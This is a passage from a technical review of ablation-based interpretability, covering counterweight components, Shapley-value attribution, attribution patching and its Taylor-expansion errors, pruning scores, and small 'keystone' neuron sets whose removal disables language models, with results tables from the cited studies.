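Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components oppose the earlier one all the time and that ablation merely releases this opposition, so no backup switches on. Suppose, for example, that a neuron adds 5 to the logit difference, a later component subtracts 60% of whatever that neuron adds, and the rest of the model adds 1. The intact logit difference is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, and without the neuron it is 1. The damage is 2, much less than the 5 the neuron added, even though the later component follows the same rule in both cases.

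A single ablation can't tell a switch from a proportional response, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the earlier neuron's signal by degrees. They gave four language models true and false versions of the same statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the signal in these neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the value from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component r to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

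E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

The term own_r is the part that does not depend on the dose, and γ_r is a fixed slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it works against the signal. A component that switched on only after a loss would instead stay flat and then rise.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of about 9% of each component's range. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could be applied to followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. On the verdict task, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked.

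The evidence for proportional release is good, but only within narrow limits. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights among them is weak evidence about components in general. The line also bends beyond λ = −1, and the results at intermediate doses do not rule out other smooth curves.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that heads respond to removals through more than one process. Its researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one after another from Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights. Heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, while the net response of backup heads grew. Another test cut only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads increased their contribution, as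 counterweights might, but the backup heads barely responded. Losing the direct path alone therefore can't easily explain the backup heads' response in the first test, though a counterweight could also receive the signal indirectly.

Ablating one component correctly measures what the model loses when only that component is removed. The result misleads readers who take it as a measure of how much the component normally contributes, or as a forecast for a model that will lose other components too.

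### Neurons too small to rank

Single ablation can also fail because the individual effects are too small to measure and do not add up to the effect of removing the group. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) examined both problems in four models that write out the intermediate steps of a solution, called a chain of thought, before answering. Two are reasoning models with about 1.5 and 7 billion weights, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained on a larger model's worked solutions. The other two are ordinary instruction-following Qwen2.5 models of matching size. All the tests used GSM8K problems.

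Mishra's test of reliability splits the calibration problems into two halves, ranks the same components on each half and correlates the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order both times, and 0 means no relation. For MLP neurons, tested in one model family, the result depended on how many the ablation removed together:

| Neurons per group | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
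| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The ranking of single neurons is essentially noise. Removing a typical neuron changed the loss on the reasoning text by 0.000024, while a sham change the size of a rounding error changed it by 0.0001. Reliable rankings appeared only at around 100 neurons, out of 250,880 in the smaller reasoning model.

For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra then compared the change in loss from removing the whole group with the sum of the changes from removing each neuron alone. The sums were negative for all 50 groups, which would predict that removing any of the groups improves the model, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases. The group effect was typically about a tenth as large as the sum in magnitude.

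Mishra attributes the disagreement to cancellation among the neurons' effects. A small measurement error shared by all the single-neuron tests could also explain it. Random errors would have made the sums positive about half the time, but a hundred small errors in the same direction would add up to a consistently negative sum. The data can't rule this out, because the single effects lie below the noise floor. Mishra also reports that the fast approximation used to score neurons failed the study's own check, correlating at only 0.65 with true ablation, and so draws conclusions about groups and not individual neurons. Under either explanation, adding up the damage from removing each neuron alone gives the wrong answer for removing the group.

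### Scoring the wrong tokens

Attention heads are larger, and their individual effects can be measured, but their ranking still depends on which tokens the experimenter scores. Mishra found that scoring the final answer hardly works for models that reason in writing, because the reasoning already contains the answer and the model only has to copy it. The loss on the answer tokens was therefore between 0.00009 and 0.0036 in all four models, so low that an ablation could show little about which heads did the reasoning. In the two distilled models, one head accounted for at least 96% of the measured importance.

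To see whether this mattered, Mishra removed the heads ranked least important until accuracy fell to half its original level, using a ranking based on the reasoning tokens. Removing the same number of heads by the answer-token ranking did far more harm:

| Model | Heads removed | Extra accuracy lost (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Instruct, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
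| Distilled, 7B | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Instruct, 7B | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The effect is clear in the smaller models, where Mishra repeated the experiment with five calibration samples. With only three samples for each 7B model, the intervals include both no effect and a large one. Before running the test, Mishra predicted that the models with the most concentrated scores would suffer most. The four results did not support this, but they are too few and too noisy to settle it.

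Results from the two 7B models also show why the choice of metric matters. The answer-token ranking gave them slightly lower loss on the reasoning text, but accuracy in the instruct model appeared to be worse. Checking only perplexity would have meant picking the ranking that probably damages reasoning more.

Mishra next tried to isolate the neurons needed specifically for reasoning by subtracting their importance on matched text without reasoning. Removing the top 1% of neurons by this score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by plain importance. The pattern was the same at 5% and 10%. Subtracting general importance therefore made it harder to find the neurons that reasoning depends on.

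A single ablation may still expose a critical component. In a preliminary test, removing the head with the most concentrated score cut accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the smaller distilled model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the larger one. Mishra draws no conclusion from this test because it used only three random control heads per model, and removing one of them in the larger model lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. The test also did not distinguish lost reasoning ability from a failure to write answers in the right format.

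### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

One way to account for interactions is to remove a component from many partly damaged versions of the network and average the results. The Shapley value does this with a formula from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Let N be the set of all n components and V(S) the performance of the network when only the components in S are working. The value of component i is

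φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the components in the set S come before i in a random ordering. The second is the gain from adding i to S. So φ_i is the average gain from adding i, over all possible orders of switching the components on.

Take a network with three components that works only if C is present together with A or B. Its performance is 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. There are six orders in which to switch the components on:

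| Order | Component that makes the network work |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Suppose a network needs C and at least one of A and B to work. If the three components are added one at a time, C completes the network in four of the six possible orders, and A and B complete it in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 4/6 for C. Single ablation gives 0, 0 and 1, because A and B can each replace the other, so it doesn't show that the network needs at least one of them.

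The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing performance among components that meets four conditions. The components' values add up to the performance being divided, a component that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable components get equal values, and when two performance measures are added together, each component's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two measures. These conditions concern the fair division of credit, and they don't guarantee that removing the component with the largest value would do the most harm.

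### Sampling instead of trying every combination

An exact calculation requires measuring the network's performance with all 2^n combinations of its n components, so researchers estimate the average from random orderings. They remove components in a random order, record the change in performance at each step, and repeat with new orders. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) added two shortcuts, each of which cuts the computation by roughly a factor of ten. The first is to abandon an ordering once the network's performance has collapsed. The second is to keep sampling only the components whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain.

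They applied the method, using mean ablation, to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (channels that each detect one pattern across an image). Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. For the four image classes they report in detail, removing filters with high class-specific Shapley values also harmed recognition of the class more than removing those ranked highest by single ablation.

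The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Inception-v3 stops working after it loses about 10% of its filters at random, so later removals in an ordering contribute almost nothing. Its Shapley values therefore mostly reflect a filter's effect when at most about a tenth of the other filters are missing, rather than its effect across all combinations.

### A network small enough to check

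*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compares single and multiple lesions in a network whose wiring could be inspected completely. It opens with a warning from an earlier experiment by Jonas and Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, to see which video games would still start. Some transistors seemed to serve only one game. Jonas and Kording called such results "grossly misleading" because each transistor performs a simple function that is not specific to any game.

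Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a small network with 12 inputs and six possible actions to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 1,652 for a human and 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings.

Among the single lesions, removing the neuron for "no action" had almost no effect, but cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. This is puzzling because removing the neuron also removes its self-connection and its ten other connections, so the larger lesion did less damage.

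One input excites the "no action" neuron, and the neuron's connection to itself inhibits it. Without that inhibition, the neuron becomes overactive and the agent keeps choosing to do nothing. Cutting the exciting input as well keeps the neuron quiet, and the agent plays normally again. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion restores behaviour that the first disrupted. Cutting the input alone changes nothing, so only cutting both connections reveals the input's part in the failure.

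The Shapley analysis ranked the "no action" neuron first, gave its self-connection a high positive value and gave the excitatory input a large negative one. Fakhar and Hilgetag consider this ranking more accurate than the one from single lesions, and it points directly to the connections that explain the failure. But the network can lose the "no action" neuron without harm, so the single lesion correctly predicts the effect of deleting only that neuron.

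They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. Lesions that changed the correlations more also did more damage, but the size of the change was unrelated to the Shapley values. Whether a measure of functional connectivity seems to predict importance can therefore depend on how a researcher defines importance.

### Larger models and richer outputs

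In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues extended the method from a single performance score to outputs with many parts. The formula stays the same, but V(S) becomes an array, and the subtraction and averaging happen separately for each entry. They call the resulting array a Shapley mode. In a network that generates faces, for example, a Shapley mode gives one filter's contribution to every pixel of 32 images.

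This detail helped identify groups of filters that affect the same feature. Removing a group associated with teeth produced faces smiling with closed lips, and removing one associated with brown hair produced blond hair. A single score for image quality might have changed little, since the faces still looked realistic.

They also applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 experts. They sampled 1,000 orderings and reduced the precision of the weights to speed up the computation, which still took just under nine days on one graphics processor. Each ordering can require 256 evaluations of the network, so the total approaches 256,000. Evaluating the intact model and then removing each expert once would take 257. For all the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 orderings would take up to 459 million evaluations without truncation or other shortcuts.

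### What an average over combinations hides

Two networks can have identical Shapley values but respond differently to damage. Suppose one network works if at least one of its three components is present, and another works only if all three are. If components are added in a random order, the first one added makes the first network work, and the last one added makes the second work. Each of a network's three components is equally likely to be in that deciding position, so all six have a Shapley value of 1/3. But removing any single component leaves the first network working and disables the second.

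A component that helps in some combinations and does harm in others can also have a small average contribution, because the gains and losses offset each other. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions alone can't reveal redundancy. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also calculated interactions between pairs of connections, which required several Shapley analyses per pair. To reduce the computation, they used 100 orderings instead of 1,000, which made the estimates less certain.

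Subset ablations avoid the problem by keeping the result for every combination of removed neurons. They show that the "an" community survives the loss of any one neuron, and they identify the larger groups whose removal breaks it. But each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations, from 64 for six neurons to more than a million for 20, so experimenters first need another way to choose which neurons to test together.

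## Estimating damage without removing every component

Ablating components one at a time takes one forward pass per component for every prompt. With a million neurons and 1,000 prompts, that is a billion passes, which would take about 116 days at 100 passes a second. Researchers therefore estimate damage from measurements on the intact model, then ablate only the components that look important.

### Attribution patching

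Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces the ablation with a gradient. Let F(a) be a performance metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation a, with the prompt and the rest of the model fixed. Ablation changes a to some replacement a′. The Taylor expansion of F around a is

F(a′) = F(a) + F′(a) · (a′ − a) + ½ F″(a) · (a′ − a)² + …

Attribution patching drops everything after the linear term, which leaves

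damage = F(a) − F(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · F′(a)

The estimate is the activation difference times the gradient. If the component outputs a vector, the product is a dot product.

A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradient for every component. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) puts the total for each pair of prompts at two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass. This total stays the same however many components the model has. Zero ablation needs only one forward pass per prompt, because the replacement value is always zero.

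The estimate is exact when F is a straight line. The almost constant neuron described earlier adds 0.8 to the logit difference per unit of activation, so at an activation of 5 the estimated damage of zero ablation is 5 × 0.8 = 4. The true drop in the logit difference is also 4, from 3 to −1.

### Where the straight line fails

Now suppose that a later layer turns the activation into

output = min(a, 1)

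and that a = 3. Zero ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true damage is 1. But the output is flat around a = 3, so the gradient is 0 and the estimated damage is (3 − 0) · 0 = 0. The output depends entirely on this component, yet the component gets the same score as one that does nothing.

The estimate can also be too high. If the output is max(a, 0) and the replacement lowers a from 1 to −3, the true damage is 1. The gradient at a = 1 is 1, so the estimate is 4.

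Errors like these are common in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for individual edges and found an R² of only 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the measurements. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the paper takes as a sign that attribution patching roughly doubles the apparent importance of edges. That interpretation is doubtful because, if the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, the two figures imply that the estimates and measurements have almost the same spread, and the slope is low mainly because they correlate poorly. The paper does show clear overestimation for one outlying edge, where the effect levels off as the activation approaches its replacement.

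### Following the whole path

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with its average along the path from a′ to a:

damage = (a − a′) · ∫₀¹ F′( a′ + t · (a − a′) ) dt

This formula is exact. In the min(a, 1) example, the gradient is 0 while a falls from 3 to 1, and 1 while it falls from 1 to 0. The average gradient is 1/3, and multiplying it by the total change in a, which is 3, gives the true damage of 1. In practice, researchers average over a few points, which can bring back some error. In this example, the midpoints of three equal steps give exactly 1, but the midpoints of two give 1.5.

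Following a separate path for each component takes more computation than ablating it once, because each point on the path needs its own forward and backward pass. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one path for the whole model instead. It blends the input vectors of the two prompts in steps, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients for all edges together. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses EAP-IG as a more accurate approximation than plain attribution patching. However, because every component changes at once along the shared path, the formula is no longer guaranteed to give the exact damage from removing one of them.

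AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) corrects two failures of the linear estimate. The first occurs when an attention head already gives one position nearly all its weight. The head then hardly responds to small changes, so its gradient is close to zero, as in the min(a, 1) example. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly after the replacement and uses the linear estimate only for what follows. The second failure occurs when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so a small error in either can hide an important component. AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at a different layer each time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Neither correction helps if the flat region lies in a later MLP block.

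In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the replacement. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network differed from that of the component's own activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, with almost no correlation between them (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

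One way to check a first-order estimate is to compute the second-order term of the Taylor expansion through the whole network, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and only components with high scores need correction. A version that splits the replacement into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. For a model of that size, integrated gradients with a separate path for each component would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

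The second derivative of min(a, 1) at a = 3 is also zero, so a single second-order correction still gives an estimate of zero damage. Zhang and Wang treat any component whose first-order estimate is exactly zero as unreliable, so their procedure would flag this one. Splitting the correction into four steps would give an estimate of 0.75. In a real model, a nearly flat region gives a tiny estimate rather than an exact zero, and if the curvature is even smaller, the score makes that estimate look reliable.

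### Scores from pruning

Engineers estimated damage long before interpretability researchers did, so that they could prune networks by deleting the parts that matter least. Their scores differ mainly in how much of the Taylor expansion they keep.

| Score | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | \|w\|, or its average over a neuron's weights | Small weights do little, whatever signals pass through them |
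| Activation magnitude | E\|a\| | Later layers are equally sensitive to every component |
| Wanda, adapted to neurons | Σ_j \|w_j\| · (typical size of input j) | The same, with the output's size judged from weights and inputs |
| Taylor saliency | E\|a · ∂L/∂a\| | The loss L follows a straight line from a to zero |
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½ h · w² | Training has reached a minimum, the loss is quadratic around it, and weights do not interact |

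Taylor saliency is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value, except that it takes the absolute value of the estimate for each input before averaging. Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1990, keeps the second-order term for a single weight w. At a minimum of the training loss the average gradient is zero, so the linear term vanishes, and setting w to zero raises the loss by about ½ h · w², where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w. Removing a large weight can therefore do little damage if the loss is nearly flat in its direction. The method leaves out the terms that involve two weights, so it assumes that the damage from removing several weights is the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. It also drops the linear term, but a large language model's gradient on one task may not be zero, even after long training.

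### Fifteen neurons at a time

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, compared several scores with real lesions. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of five neurons (among others), so setting each of these neurons to zero in turn gave 150 lesions. They measured the drop in accuracy on 60,000 test images, then correlated the ranking by damage with the ranking by each score:

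| Score | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Variation in activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Taylor saliency | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

None of the first five scores had a significant correlation in all three layers. Taylor saliency's correlation was positive in each layer but −0.30 across all 150 lesions, because its scale differs between layers. Gutknecht and colleagues note that most neurons were saturated (close to the limit of their range on almost every image), so their activations gave little information about their importance. Saturation in later layers may also have weakened the gradients behind Taylor saliency, as in the min(a, 1) example.

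Vulnerability, their own measure, did much better. For neuron i it is

v_i = I(X_i ; Y | X_−i) / I(X ; Y)

where I is mutual information, Y is the correct digit, X is the activity of the whole layer and X_−i is the activity of all its neurons except i. It is the share of the layer's information about the digit that nobody could recover from the other neurons. A neuron with an exact duplicate has a vulnerability of zero, however active it is.

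A low vulnerability doesn't guarantee that a lesion will be harmless, because later layers may be unable to use the information that remains in other neurons. The measure is also hard to apply to large layers. In a second network, with layers of up to 2,048 neurons, vulnerability was zero everywhere to within numerical error, so it could not rank the neurons. In a layer that large, the activations of the other neurons are probably enough to identify each training image.

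### An audit in five language models

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, ran a much larger test, on five language models with 1 to 12 billion weights. They treated each row of a weight matrix as a component. Each row produces one output channel of a linear layer in an attention or MLP block, and the models have between 377,000 and 3.5 million of these rows. They ranked all the rows in a model by each score, set a share of them to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

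Besides random ranking and simple pruning scores, they tested integrated gradients with 16 steps and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the model's output backwards among its components by fixed rules. A consensus score averages the ranks from these two. The table gives perplexities for Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 10.6 intact:

| Ranking | Lowest 5% removed | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 5% removed |
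|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 760,000 | 101 |
| Weight magnitude | 91,800 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 |
| Wanda | 77,800 | 360,000 | 38,100 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 140,000 | 715,000 |
| LRP | 71 | 830 | 611,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 13 | 98 | 653,000 |
| Consensus | 13 | 66 | 3,260,000 |

LRP, integrated gradients and their consensus were far better at identifying the rows whose removal would do the least damage. When the lowest-ranked 30% of rows were removed, perplexity stayed below 1,000 in all five models under these three rankings, but rose above 48,000 under every other ranking. When only 5% were removed, choosing the rows with the smallest weights did more damage than choosing rows at random. Removing 30% by the consensus ranking still lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 0.671 to 0.392.

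The last column matters more for finding critical components. There, removing the top 5% of rows by mean activation ruined the model about as thoroughly as removing the top 5% by the gradient-based scores, and the two smaller Llama models gave similar results. High activation may be a reasonable way to find candidates, as some searches for keystone neurons assume, even though low activation is poor evidence that a row is dispensable. But 5% of this model is about 69,000 rows, so the test can't show whether the very top of the ranking is in the right order. Removing 5% of rows at random also gave two very different results, 5,647 and 101, possibly because a few rows whose removal is extremely damaging fell into some samples and not others.

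Part of the advantage comes from choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues built controls that removed the same number of rows from each layer as a given score did, but chose the rows at random. The control for integrated gradients reached a perplexity of 1,301, against 98 for the score itself, so the score's choice of rows within layers clearly helped. The control for LRP reached 459, better than LRP's own 830. At this removal rate, LRP seems to have beaten the random ranking because of the layers it cut from, and its choice of rows within them didn't help.

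The audit also shows that a repeatable ranking can be wrong. Wanda's rankings from 8 and 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.9998, compared with 0.913 for LRP. Mishra's split-half test can therefore show that a ranking is noise, but passing it does not show that the ranking predicts damage.

### Attributions that add up exactly

A researcher can avoid Taylor error by making the model linear before computing the attributions. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) did this for FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images by refining noise in steps. They replaced MLP blocks with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce a block's output using only a few active features at a time. To find what drives a chosen feature on one input, they froze the attention patterns, the scaling factors and the set of active features. The remaining computation is linear, so each earlier feature's contribution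 is its activation times a gradient. These contributions add up exactly to the chosen feature's input, apart from a constant.

The sum is exact only while those parts stay frozen. Suppressing a feature in the real generator can change the attention patterns and switch other features on or off, so the predictions need to be tested by intervention. Mazur and colleagues scaled features up or down during generation and let the other blocks respond normally. Annotators then labelled the images without knowing which intervention had produced them. In one experiment, the researchers tried to override the model's bias towards a certain colour. Changing features chosen from the attribution graph destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together. It also corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone.

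These comparisons support choosing features by attribution rather than by correlated activity. They don't test how well attribution predicts the size of each effect, because the outcome is a label on a finished image. The examples also came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so attribution may be less useful for a feature picked at random.

### From a score to a shortlist

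Once a score has narrowed a million neurons to 1,000 candidates, ablating each of them on 1,000 prompts takes a million passes, or under three hours at the rate assumed above. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) studies how best to choose which components to measure when the number of passes is limited. Measuring those with the largest estimates can miss the largest errors, because a large estimate need not have a large error. In the paper's GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

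One method first measures a random sample of components spread evenly over the ranking of estimates. It corrects the estimates for all unmeasured components by the median error in that sample, then uses the remaining computation to measure the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation to measure only the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so measuring a component on a few prompts can correct the estimate of its average effect on others. For factual completion, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79%.

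A random sample can also reveal critical components missing from the shortlist, but it can't prove that the shortlist is complete. If none of 300 randomly chosen neurons is critical, the true share could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or 10,000 neurons in a model with a million, and keystone components are much rarer than that.

Researchers can therefore use a score to pick candidates if it has been checked against ablation on the same kind of component and missing a few critical components is acceptable. To call a candidate critical, they need to remove it and compare the damage with a control. They also need to remove a component before calling it dispensable, because a score of zero may mean that the component has no effect or that the output is saturated.

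Measuring the damage from losing a set of components still requires removing them together, because first-order estimates add up and so leave out any interaction between components. If the output is min(a + b, 1) and a = b = 3, removing either component alone does no damage and removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0, but attribution patching estimates zero damage in all three cases. EAP-IG could do better because it moves both activations together. If both fall steadily to zero along its path, each component gets a score of 0.5, which is also its Shapley value, and the two scores add up to the damage from removing both.

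## Small sets of neurons whose joint removal disables a language model

Researchers have found very small critical sets without trying every combination of neurons. They rank neurons by a measurement on the intact model, then remove more and more of them, starting from the top, until the model fails.

### A search with four prompts

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, use this approach to find what they call keystone neurons. They define a neuron as a row or column of any of six weight matrices, known as projections, in a transformer layer. In the attention heads, the query and key projections determine the attention weights, the value projection determines what a head reads, and the output projection writes the result to the residual stream. In the MLP block, the up-projection computes values from the stream and the down-projection writes back to it. By this definition,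 Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons, nearly three times its 458,752 MLP neurons.

The search has five steps:

1. They give the model four prompts: a multiple-choice question, a competition maths problem, a request for a short Python function and a school maths problem in Chinese.
2. The model writes a full response to each prompt p. For each neuron i, they average the size of its activation over the T tokens of the response: A_i(p) = (1/T) Σ_t |a_i(p, t)|
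3. For each prompt, they keep a fixed top fraction of the neurons in each projection of each layer.
4. They discard every neuron that did not make the list for all four prompts.
5. They set the most active of the remaining neurons to zero, run a set of benchmarks, and repeat with larger fractions to see where performance collapses.

Ranking within each projection keeps the layers with the largest activations from filling the whole list. Because the second step takes the absolute value, a neuron counts as active whether its output is strongly positive or strongly negative.

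### Ninety neurons out of a million

The benchmarks are MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), MATH500 (competition maths), MGSM (school maths in several languages) and EvalPlus (writing Python functions). Ji and colleagues also measured perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. Each random set in the table has as many neurons as the keystone set above it:

| Condition | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus | C4 perplexity |
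|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, intact | 0.713 | 0.496 | 0.792 | 0.532 | 11.8 |
| 90 keystone neurons zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 522 |
| 90 random neurons zeroed | 0.706 | 0.486 | 0.770 | 0.545 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, intact | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.842 | 0.669 | 15.7 |
| 126 keystone neurons zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |
| 126 random neurons zeroed | 0.824 | 0.638 | 0.856 | 0.651 | 17.2 |

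All four scores fell to zero in all 19 models tested. The sets ranged from 22 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model. In all but one model, they made up less than 0.2% of the neurons.

The 90 neurons are 0.0072% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The community importance index from ecology, applied to the MMLU score, is therefore

CI = [(0.713 − 0) / 0.713] · (1 / 0.000072) ≈ 13,900

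The score fell to zero on all four benchmarks, so the first factor is 1 in each case. The index therefore depends only on the size of the set and is the same for all four. If the model had fallen only to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing, the index would still be about 9,000. Zeroing a random 1% of the neurons lowered MMLU to 0.497, which gives an index of about 30, hundreds of times lower.

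The search also gives similar sets when the prompts change. Ji and colleagues repeated it with five groups of four prompts and compared the resulting sets A and B by their overlap:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average overlap ranged from 74% to 97% across models. But every group contained the same four kinds of prompt, including a school maths problem in Chinese, so the test doesn't show how much overlap there would be with poetry or a long conversation.

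### Harder comparisons

Removing 90 random neurons is a weak control, so Ji and colleagues added stronger ones. In one, they drew all the random neurons from a single type of projection. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored at least 0.702 on MMLU whichever type they chose, so the type of projection alone can't explain the collapse.

Another control zeroed the neurons with the largest weights. This lowered the MATH500 score from 0.496 to 0.295 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.748 to 0.108 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the MMLU score also fell from 0.757 to 0.452. Neurons with large weights therefore matter in the Qwen model, though removing them didn't bring any score to zero.

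Ji and colleagues also enlarged the random set until Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed as badly as it had without the keystone neurons:

| Random neurons zeroed | MMLU | MATH500 | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,408 | 0.705 | 0.478 | 12.0 |
| 14,272 | 0.497 | 0.130 | 19.0 |
| 43,136 | 0.214 | 0 | 142 |
| 71,936 | 0.186 | 0 | 447 |
| 144,064 | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |

Removing random neurons brought all four benchmark scores to zero only at 144,064 neurons, 1,600 times the size of the 90-neuron keystone set. Removing the keystone set raised perplexity about as much as removing 72,000 random neurons, or slightly more.

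The search picked the keystone neurons by their activation, but none of these controls matches them in activation, so the size of the keystone neurons' outputs could account for some of the damage. A good control would be a set of neurons that are just as active, but on only one or two of the four prompts. If removing those neurons also disabled the model, being active on every task would not be what makes a neuron critical.

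Zeroing 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B as a control, about 0.01% of the total, lowered its MATH500 score by 30 points, while MMLU and MGSM rose slightly. The random set is very unlikely to have included a keystone neuron, so something else made the maths score fragile. All the Qwen3 models and the three DeepSeek models distilled for reasoning, seven in total, lost between 14 and 37 points on MATH500 after random removal, while none of the other twelve models lost more than 6. This may be because the seven tend to write long solutions, which leave more room for an error to derail the answer, but the results can't confirm it.

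Li and Subramani's necessity measure subtracts the damage done by removing the control set. On MATH500, necessity is 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.68 for Qwen3-8B, even though both models scored zero without their keystone neurons.

### Holding the neurons at a constant value

The keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have high average activations that vary little from token to token, relative to their size. They look like the almost constant neuron described earlier, which could be replaced by its mean without harm. Ji and colleagues tested whether constants could also replace the keystone neurons. They fixed each neuron at its average over a response, and separately at its value for the first generated token, taking these values from each of the four prompts in turn. The model scored zero on all four benchmarks every time.

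Ji and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the exact activation at each token. This is plausible, but the test has two weaknesses. Fixing 90 neurons at once may produce combinations of activations that never occur in training, and they report no control run with 90 random neurons. They also took the averages from the model's own responses, so a neuron that matters mainly while the model processes the prompt may have been fixed at the wrong value. Optimal ablation would be a fairer test because it searches for the constant that does the least harm.

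Another test replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and projection. Benchmark scores again fell to zero, and the average C4 perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose to 3,647, compared with 522 when the keystone neurons were zeroed. The extra damage must come from the substitutes, so this test doesn't show how much damage came from losing the original neurons.

Ji and colleagues also multiplied the outputs of the keystone neurons by a common factor in two Qwen2.5 models. Performance fell steeply when the factor was fairly close to 1 but not equal to it. When they scaled random neurons instead, performance held up over a much wider range of factors.

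### Collapse at the last neuron

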